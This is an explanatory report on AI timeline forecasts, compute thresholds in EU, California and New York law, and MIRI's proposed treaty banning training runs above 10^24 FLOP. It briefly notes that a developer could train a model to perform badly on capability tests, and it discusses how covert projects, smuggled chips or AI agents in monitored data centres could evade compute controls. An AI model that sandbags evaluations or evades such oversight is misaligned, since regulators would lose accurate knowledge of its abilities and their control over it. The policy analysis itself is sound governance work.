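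In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that AI companies don't expect models to learn as people do anytime soon. The companies pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, which would be pointless if models could soon pick up such tools on the job. He also found it implausible that automated researchers would discover human-like learning without a child's ability to learn. As he partly acknowledges, though, companies may pay for these environments because teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it. After debating Greenblatt in August, he thought it plausible that AI could make several years of progress in one year once it automates research.

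The evidence from messy work supports the sceptics better. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes several trials in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). An AI running a café in Stockholm hired baristas and found suppliers, but it also invented the floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way of cooking them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On a new test that simulates a month of office work, the best model completed everything required in about 3 per cent of tasks. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, and Wiblin thinks the models are improving at such work, but nobody can tell whether they are improving faster or slower than at programming.

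### What the forecasters disagree about

The rows differ partly because they forecast different milestones. Greenblatt's median is early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for parity in everything needed to maintain the AI industry and win a war. But the panel's median for AGI is about seventeen years after Greenblatt's, even though its definition of AGI is, if anything, a lower bar than beating people at every job, since it excludes physical work and a tenth of the tasks. Requiring a majority of the panel to agree might add a few years. Alexander's definition is close to the panel's, but his median is sixteen years earlier.

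The larger disagreement is over how much we can infer about the rest of a job from an AI's success on checkable tasks. Greenblatt treats that success as strong evidence, because companies can train on anything they can check and much of AI research has measurable results. But he also reports that research judgement improves much more slowly than general skill as an agent. Wiblin lists four questions that divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who expect it in 15 to 25 years. The first is how much skill at checkable work carries over to uncheckable work. The second is which skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without people, since a great many fast but mediocre researchers might be enough. The others are whether current training methods can produce abilities such as original insight, and whether automated research would stall for lack of computation.

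Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with half as much of each input. On average, respondents thought a smaller fall in the price of computation would have slowed progress the most, and less algorithmic progress or researcher effort the least. Anyone who agrees has reason to expect little progress from millions of automated researchers working with a fixed stock of chips. The answers may be unreliable, because suspiciously many respondents chose exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

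### What the revisions say about the forecasts

Forecasters should revise their dates as they learn more, but a forecaster who uses all the available evidence cannot predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it now. The dates in the HLMI surveys moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022 and thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that all five had shortened their estimates. Such consistent revisions in one direction suggest that many forecasters reacted too slowly. The AI Futures Project is a partial exception, since it moved its dates later in 2025 before moving them earlier in 2026.

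This is a reason to suspect that the older medians are too late, but it doesn't make the shortest current forecast the best one. Several of the short forecasts rely on the same METR report. No one has a track record of predicting AGI, and good results on shorter questions may not carry over. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects, and the questions ran for years at most.

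AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of predictions about 2025. The respondents had short timelines, with a median of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. They were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Their accuracy on benchmarks is limited evidence for short timelines, because the dispute is about how soon progress on benchmarks will lead to AI that can do whole jobs.

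Christiano says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that his estimate of the risk of an AI takeover cannot be derived from a quantitative model or comparable past cases. Much the same is true of his one-in-three chance of superintelligence. Any single median, whether 2031 or 2050, is therefore a poor basis for a plan. Probabilities for the near future are more useful, and they can be compared without settling on a median. In 2023, before any of the recent acceleration, researchers already gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027. The expert panel has one of the latest medians among the forecasts of 2026, but its forecast still implies a chance of about one in five by 2039.

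## Laws that use a training-compute threshold

Forecasters disagree about how much computation a dangerous AI would take, but since 2023 several governments have set compute thresholds in law, measured in FLOP. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold takes on legal duties, mostly to assess the model's risks and report on them. None of the laws adopted so far limits how large a model anyone may train.

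| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Report training plans, safety-test results and security measures to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force, threshold under review | Test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents |
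| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's, plus registration for large companies |

### What crossing each threshold triggers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first training-compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

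*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of parameters, its training data and how many businesses use it. EU legislators kept the 10^25 figure when they amended the Act in 2026, but the Commission describes it as "currently under review". The Commission's guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates language counts as general-purpose and its provider has lighter duties on transparency and copyright.

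California's law has two tiers, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and every three months send the state a summary of the risks from using their own models internally.

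New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators rewrote it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. The new text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, allows 72 hours for incident reports and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also bars large companies from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement only lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the clause amounts to a register of developers rather than a ban. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warned that the Justice Department could challenge the act, after a White House order aimed at curbing such state laws.

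The laws also count more computation than most outside estimates do. The EU includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. California and New York include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even when the developer applies them to an older model. A model that Epoch AI estimates to be just below a threshold could therefore be above it in law. The thresholds refer to total operations, although news reports and a California legislative committee have described them as operations per second.

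### Where the numbers came from

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, the leading models of 2023. The Act's preamble calls it an "initial threshold", based on the state of the art when the law took effect. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP was about five times GPT-4's training compute and above that of every model known at the time. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the American figure an "arbitrary threshold".

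Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, defended the 10^26 threshold in a letter quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* He argued that it excluded many models that, on current evidence, "lack the ability to cause critical harm". Testers had examined the models below the threshold and judged them safe enough. Their findings are evidence of where danger had not yet appeared in 2024, but they don't show whether it begins at 10^26, 10^28 or somewhere else.

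Cost was the other consideration. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out what a developer would pay to reach each line. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (8 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 35 million chip-hours ≈ $69 million

He added 50% for failed runs and bugs, which brought the total to about $104 million for 10^26 FLOP and $10.4 million for 10^25. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, so at 2024 prices its two tests would have covered almost the same models. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies can afford to train models above a fixed FLOP threshold. SB 53 dropped the cost test and relies on the $500 million revenue tier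 to spare smaller companies the heavier duties.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Nothing in the statute connects that harm to its training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

The clauses for updating the thresholds also follow the frontier rather than danger. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, how to keep the law's definition focused on models at the frontier. A threshold that follows the frontier has to rise as training runs grow, whereas one based on danger would have to fall as better training methods reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model.

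### How many models the thresholds cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected that the computation available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that companies would use 30 to 40 per cent of it to train models for release. They then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

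| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU would end up regulating far more models than it expected, and the count of 30 a year later suggests he was right.

If the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grew by the same factor every year, the median forecast would imply about ten by December 2026. Public estimates add at least Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra to the two models of April 2025. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, implying that a few took more. The known total is therefore perhaps five or six. That is a minimum, because developers seldom publish their training compute, so the forecast may still prove accurate. But Anthropic's disclosure casts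 doubt on the assumption that companies will keep dividing their computation among model sizes as they did before reasoning models. If they put more of it into reinforcement learning, experiments and running models for longer, fewer models will exceed 10^26 FLOP than Kumar and Manning expected, even though AI will be no less capable.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. By their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would make a regulator's workload easier to plan. However, a model could drop out of coverage because a competitor had trained one with more compute, even though the first model had become no safer.

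### Training compute as a first filter

Pistillo and colleagues want regulators to use training compute as a filter to identify the models that deserve a closer look, then base any further decisions on tests of each model. They do not argue that training compute measures danger. Lennart Heim, a co-author of the article, had made a similar case with Leonie Koessler in 2024.

Like MIRI, they value the FLOP count because a regulator can know it before training and check it afterwards, for instance against a cloud company's bill for chip-hours. Tests of a model's abilities come later, and Pistillo and colleagues point out other weaknesses. No standard set of tests exists, so two evaluators may reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, and a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly.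 Testing every model would also be expensive, whereas a threshold of 10^26 FLOP leaves out most small companies and almost all universities.

In a July 2024 paper, Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in their present form. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators who rely on it overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She found "no clear scientific support" for using the thresholds as a measure of risk and thought they would probably fail. Newsom argued similarly in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised ones became just as dangerous.

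Specialised models are the clearest evidence that a training-compute threshold can miss dangerous systems. Researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, so that it looked for toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. Pistillo and colleagues cite this case and accept that a general threshold would miss such a program. Biden's order partly addressed the problem by setting a much lower threshold for biological models, which neither California nor New York has copied.

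Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, replied to critics that the FLOP count is the best measure available and that its faults are a poor reason to do nothing. This is a reasonable defence of having some threshold, but it doesn't help a regulator judge how many dangerous models a particular threshold will miss. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error because that model may never be tested, whereas including a harmless one only creates some paperwork for its developer.

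### Two cases of strong models with little compute

MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than half the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's. GPT-4, an older and weaker model, is well above the EU's threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for California's legislators, lists R1 with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of modern frontier models. However, the bill's definition of "frontier model" excludes R1.

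This supports Hooker's view that compute is a poor way to rank models. Pistillo and colleagues had already noted that work after pretraining can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times more compute would, and they suggested lowering the threshold to leave a margin for this. With a 30-fold margin, a regulator worried about models at 10^26 FLOP would start examining them at about 3 × 10^24, just low enough to include R1. But a lower threshold means more models to examine, and in 2025 more than 200 models already exceeded 10^23.

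A defender of the filter can also point out that OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 before R1, so outsiders had some time to study what such models could do before a cheaper one appeared. On this view, the filter only has to catch the first model with each new ability, and governments can use the time before others match it to prepare.

Some of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, so nobody had a larger model for them to learn from. If McCandlish counted computation as the statute does, SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report on those models and only encourages it to report safety incidents involving them. Anthropic supported the bill and can publish the same information voluntarily, but a legal duty matters most for companies that wouldn't. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of the Claude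 models. The Commission can also designate the rest, a power that California's law doesn't include.

An earlier draft of SB 53 also covered foundation models below the compute threshold, but legislators removed them to satisfy the bill's opponents. The Department of Technology could recommend putting them back. It has been instructed to favour definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, and a revenue threshold meets both conditions about as well as a FLOP threshold does. A rule that applied to every general-purpose model from a company with more than $500 million in revenue would cover all of Anthropic's models, whatever their training compute, but would miss a strong model that a small company trained cheaply.

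## The proposal to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP

Under all of these laws, a developer may train a model of any size as long as it meets its duties to test and report. In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft that would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP anywhere in the world. It has fifteen articles with commentary, written for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The ban would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

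### What the draft forbids

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without any declaration |
| Training a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer declares the run in advance; inspectors approve and monitor it |
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training a model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |
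| Research that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | Monitored or banned |

A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would collect the declarations, inspect facilities and keep a list of approved training techniques. The United States and China would form a council above it, and either could veto its decisions. In an emergency the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. The technical body could also exempt projects such as self-driving cars and medical models, even if their training runs exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

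The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP. Chips run faster on numbers stored with fewer bits, so a developer might otherwise try to stay under the cap by counting each 8-bit operation as half a FLOP.

For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the articles require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, but the commentary describes a rule of "reporting but not approval". That description may be left over from an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That version allowed a run to go ahead if the inspecting agency had not replied within 30 days.

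Crossing these thresholds would have far heavier consequences than crossing California's. The draft presumes that anyone who crosses them without permission is trying to build an ASI, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Other countries could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the facility. But the authors call their numbers guesses that need further study.

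### The reasons for each number

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk. A cap that is too low would give up a great deal of value, but one that is too high could be disastrous. Since nobody knows how much computation an ASI or an automated AI researcher would take, MIRI prefers to err on the low side, and compares setting the cap to driving through fog towards a cliff.

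The authors chose 10^24 FLOP because they did not expect a model trained with that much computation to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, and they wanted a margin for better ones. They imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after they wrote it, by which time the same computation would produce a more capable model.

Several well-known models are just above the cap. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took slightly more. Even GPT-3.5, from 2022, took more than twice the cap. Scher and colleagues find precedents for setting a limit below what countries already have. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

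The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident. Sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to reach it, and models of that size had so far seemed harmless.

The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP targets models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they can stop people from making large changes to them. The limit would rule out some kinds of changes that developers have already made. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and the estimates of the two models' training compute differ by about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit. Both estimates are rounded, so the true difference could be much smaller.

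MIRI acknowledges that the world would be "taking a gamble" that nobody can train an ASI with 10^24 FLOP and the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. With the training recipes of late 2026, that gamble looks fairly safe. GPT-6 Astra took about a thousand times as much computation to train as the cap allows and is not a superintelligence, so the same recipe with a thousandth of the computation should produce something weaker. One way to make up for the smaller training run would be to let the model reason for much longer, since the cap does not limit the computation used to run a model.

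The proposal is also a gamble that secret research after the agreement begins won't make 10^22 FLOP enough for an ASI. This is harder to judge, because nobody would check which algorithms a developer used in training runs below 10^22 FLOP.

### How long sixteen chips would take

The cluster limit is meant to make the cap enforceable. If inspectors watch every larger cluster, a cheat has to work with sixteen chips or fewer, and the authors calculate how long that would take. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and they assume that it achieves half of that in practice:

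16 × 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.5 × 730 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 10^24 FLOP

They describe 50 per cent utilisation as realistic but optimistic, so a real run would probably take longer.

Scher and colleagues did the same calculation for other sizes of cluster and estimated when the authorities would have registered all of them:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
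|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The authorities would find a cluster of 16 to 1,000 chips at about the time it could finish a forbidden run, which leaves no margin for delay. The table also conflicts with the draft's deadline, which gives countries 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 chips and move it to a monitored facility.

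The two-year figure applies only to training a new model. Sixteen chips could reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so someone who downloaded a strong model could break that limit on hardware that nobody monitors. Post-training can matter a great deal, as OpenAI's reasoning models showed.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August 2025 talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) put the limit at eight. The book by Yudkowsky and Soares treats eight as clearly safe. The published draft allows sixteen but says the technical body might have to reduce the number to eight, which would double the time needed to reach the cap to about four years. The draft uses sixteen partly because smaller clusters are harder to find.

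### Why the cap depends on limits on research

A cap on computation weakens as developers improve their algorithms. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep the same level of control. A threshold of sixteen chips would have to fall to about five after one year and about half a chip after three. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so after three years two to six ordinary computers could do the work of the original sixteen chips. Scher later estimated a 20-fold yearly fall in the computation needed to catch up with existing models, and at that rate a single H100 could do that work after one year.

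Scher and colleagues do not think it would be practical or morally acceptable to monitor home computers, so they propose restricting research on better training methods for general AI, training across scattered small clusters, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and faster or more efficient chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

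They also worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency. By the estimate they use, the Transformer cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A steady threefold decline each year would at least give governments warning.

Even slow progress would add up over a long halt. If training recipes became 26 per cent more efficient each year, slightly less than Byrnes's estimate for core learning algorithms alone, a training run at the cap would match Astra after thirty years. A few people could also do research on core algorithms quietly. The technical body could lower the cap in response, but only if the United States and China both agreed.

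A new kind of algorithm could make the cap ineffective much sooner. The cap happens to equal Cotra's unadjusted lifetime figure, so a program that learned as efficiently as a person could reach human level without exceeding it. Byrnes's guess for a brain-like algorithm is below even the monitoring threshold, so a developer would not have to declare the run. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement "would not be robust" to the success of such methods.

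They hope the research limits can be enforced, since few people can do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The list of approved techniques would also help, because an unfamiliar method in a declared run would be evidence of illegal research. But they concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect, and Scher called checking the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

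### Why older and larger models stay in use

The draft would let people keep using every model trained before the agreement, whatever its size. If it took effect today, companies could still run Astra, which was trained with a thousand times the computation the cap allows, but nobody could train a new model with as much computation as GPT-3.5.

The proposal would let people keep using existing AI, partly because nobody can recall open weights that have already been released and partly to preserve the benefits of that AI. This is also meant to give governments a reason to join, since only members could own large numbers of AI chips. A country that signed could keep its data centres as long as inspectors could verify how they were being used.

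Inspectors would find it easier to detect training than to judge what a running model is doing. Chips training a large model exchange far more data with one another than chips answering users' questions do. Limiting the connections between groups of chips would therefore make large training runs very inefficient while leaving ordinary use almost unaffected. Restricting only training works as long as no existing model is dangerous to run. Scher said that allowing inference and small experiments made sense because, to his knowledge, nobody had trained a dangerous model, and that governments would otherwise have to draw the line elsewhere.

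### What AI's role in research does to the plan

In November 2025 MIRI described the frontier models of the time as "not yet dangerous in the relevant sense". Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence substantially just by running. They imagined the agreement starting between November 2026 and November 2027. MIRI's May 2026 summary left the thresholds unchanged.

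The first judgement has held up better than the second. METR thought the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but it guessed that AI had caused most of the recent acceleration at the company.

Scher and colleagues had already explained why this would matter. A model that can automate much of AI development, they wrote, could help find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware, so governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. The 2026 conference version adds that the agreement aims to stop progress before anyone builds a general AI that could automate AI research. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect an AI that can do all AI research during 2027 if nobody slows development. If they are right, such an AI could exist before the agreement starts, and the rule for older models would make it legal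 to run.

AI systems that can do AI research would also weaken the plan for enforcing the research limits, which depends on human researchers being few and willing to talk. A secret project with five people and thousands of AI agents has far fewer potential whistleblowers than one with five hundred people. MIRI did foresee that the limits would be harder to verify if many people had access to such systems.

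The limits on computation would still slow such a project. Running thousands of agents takes far more than sixteen chips, so the project would need a data centre, either hidden or monitored. It would also have to test new ideas, and large tests would be illegal. How much protection this gives depends on how large the experiments have to be. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, found in a study of pretraining innovations that about half needed only small experiments, which would fit inside an unmonitored cluster.

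In a monitored data centre, the agents' work would be hard to tell from ordinary use, because an inspector who sees that no training is taking place learns little about whether the models are writing advertisements or designing a training algorithm. Scher and colleagues say that controls on the use of models would be more invasive than those in the draft, and may become impossible if AI advances much further. Their articles do require owners to switch off chips if the technical body cannot be sure that the chips are free of prohibited activity. Applied strictly to AI research, that rule could shut down the facilities that run the strongest models and remove much of the benefit that Scher and colleagues wanted to keep.

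METR's evidence is a good reason to treat the draft's rule for older models as provisional, and to decide before signing which models would be too capable at research to leave in general use. It doesn't show that the draft has already failed, because it concerns a company with very large numbers of chips, where AI still speeds up research mainly by helping people.

### The critics and the authors' answers

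The 10^24 FLOP cap is a tenth of the threshold in EU law and a hundredth of California's. A reader who commented on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds said politicians might dismiss the cap because their own laws don't treat such models as frontier models. The reader still supported the proposal, and suspected that lawmakers had based their numbers on political feasibility rather than an analysis of safety. MIRI agreed, and hoped its reasoning about safety would also be useful to regulators now.

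Another reader thought the cluster limit too strict. The reader calculated that sixteen H100s at half speed would need almost 2,000 years to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used for the largest runs of 2025, none of which had caused a catastrophe. Even with a tenfold improvement in algorithms, 64 chips would take about fifty years. The authors replied that the limit was meant to prevent runs above 10^24 FLOP, not 5 × 10^26, and that algorithms had improved far more than tenfold over the past fifty years. The second reply is stronger, although it assumes that the research limits would not hold back progress very well.

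Other critics accept the need for international control but would set the limits higher. They want researchers to study the most capable models that people can still control, because such models could help solve the safety problem. They also fear that a decades-long halt would collapse before the problem is solved. Scher and colleagues answer that early general AI may be neither controllable nor able to solve the problem, and that relying on it would be an irresponsible gamble.

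The cap may also be too high. In the same discussion of MIRI's thresholds, a reader thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours of work on one H100, would be enough for an ASI. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, so the reader wanted a plan that didn't depend on enforcing one. The draft's only defence against this case is its research limits. MIRI considered a stricter plan to destroy existing chips and close the factories, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. It rejected this plan as too costly for the extra safety, provided that governments can track the chips.

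The remaining objection is that countries would cheat with covert projects, a fear MIRI describes as common. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents from their size, heat and power lines. They expect detection to be difficult below 100 chips, and MIRI concedes that governments probably couldn't monitor the sixteen-chip limit reliably. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A thousand of these chips working together could reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in twelve days.

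For suspected sites, the draft relies on whistleblowers, each country's own spies, and inspections at 24 hours' notice. But both the United States and China would have to approve each inspection, so either could block a search of its own territory. The earlier version required only a majority on a council of fifteen. The authors made the change when they replaced a central international agency with an agreement run by the two leading powers, which they thought would suit those powers' wish to rely on their own intelligence. The other side could still learn something from a refusal, and the draft leaves it free to act on its suspicions.

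## Does not knowing justify a low limit?

MIRI's main reason for its low cap is that nobody knows how much computation an ASI would take. That reasoning can be separated from the clauses of its draft, and it applies to a limit in any unit. It has five steps:

1. Nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train an ASI, and serious estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.
2. Developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it.
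3. If the model turns out to be a dangerous ASI, people may be unable to undo the mistake.
4. A cap that is too low costs less than a cap that is too high.
5. Governments should therefore set the cap below the amount of computation that developers have already used without disaster.

The evidence for the first two steps is strong. Cotra's anchors have medians from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, and Pachocki could not predict which abilities would come with which loss, even with OpenAI's full records. Most of the dispute is about the third and fourth steps. The fifth step also does not follow from the first four. If a government knows only that runs of up to 10^27 FLOP have not produced an ASI, those four steps support a cap of about 10^27 FLOP, and a cap a thousand times lower needs a separate justification.

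### The driver in the fog

MIRI compares the situation to that of a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but has almost no idea how far away it is, and argues that the correct decision is to "slam on the brakes". The comparison is good in that nobody can find the dangerous level of computation by approaching it and checking.

But the driver knows the cliff exists, whereas people disagree about whether an ASI trained in the next few years would be a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes people can build AI safely and make the risks very small. A driver who thought there was a one-in-fifty chance of a cliff would slow down, but might still keep going.

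The comparison with a stopped car also understates the danger. A stopped car stays where it is, but ability can keep growing under a fixed cap because training recipes improve. If recipes become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^28 FLOP today will take 10^27 in about two years. This is the missing reason for setting the cap below the largest run so far. MIRI lists algorithmic progress as a secondary consideration, but it accounts for much of the gap between 10^27 and 10^24. The rest is a margin for the possibility that current models are already close to dangerous.

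It also matters whether waiting would reduce the uncertainty. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that stopping too early prevents people from learning when the dangerous period will come. MIRI's partial answer is that scaling laws give poor forecasts today because algorithms and data keep changing, and if a halt froze both, researchers might be able to make solid predictions from small runs. They would still have to work out what abilities a model with a given predicted loss would have.

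### A toy model

Suppose that the computation needed for an ASI is equally likely to lie anywhere from 10^24 to 10^34 FLOP on a logarithmic scale. Each of the ten orders of magnitude then has a 10 per cent chance of containing the requirement, and the risk that a run at the cap would be enough is:

risk = (log₁₀(cap) − 24) ÷ 10

Each tenfold rise in the cap adds 10 percentage points to the risk. A cap of 10^25 FLOP carries a risk of 10 per cent and a cap of 10^27 a risk of 30 per cent.

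GPT-6 Astra's training run took almost 10^27 FLOP and did not produce an ASI. That rules out the bottom three orders of magnitude, at least for the training recipes of late 2026, and spreads all the probability over the remaining seven. The risk is now zero for any cap up to 10^27 FLOP, but each tenfold increase above that adds 14 percentage points instead of 10.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP is a thousandth of Astra's run. Efficiency gains would close that gap in a little over six years if efficiency triples each year, and in three years if it grows tenfold each year. After that, the risk grows by about 7 percentage points a year at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one. The table gives the risk when the cap begins and five years later for three rates of improvement. The lowest rate, 1.3-fold a year, is close to Byrnes's estimate for core learning algorithms alone.

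| Cap (FLOP) | At the start | After 5 years at 1.3-fold | After 5 years at 3-fold | After 5 years at 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| 10^25 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 43% |
| 10^26 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 57% |
| 10^27 | 0% | 8% | 34% | 71% |
| 10^28 | 14% | 22% | 48% | 86% |

If research slows to a 1.3-fold gain a year, a cap of 10^26 is as safe as one of 10^24 for five years. If recipes keep improving tenfold a year, even the cap of 10^24 fails within that time. Slowing the gain from threefold to 1.3-fold a year for five years reduces the risk by as much as lowering the cap 65-fold. MIRI's limits on research therefore matter at least as much as the FLOP cap, although they are much harder to enforce.

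### What the toy model leaves out

The meaning of "equally likely" depends on the scale. If every number of FLOP between 10^24 and 10^34 were equally likely, rather than every tenfold step, 90 per cent of the probability would lie above 10^33, and a cap of 10^30 would carry a risk of one in ten thousand. Complete ignorance does not favour either the linear or the logarithmic scale. The logarithmic scale is more reasonable because forecasters multiply several uncertain factors together, so their errors multiply too. The end points of the range are still guesses. With an upper limit of 10^44, each tenfold step above Astra would add 6 percentage points instead of 14.

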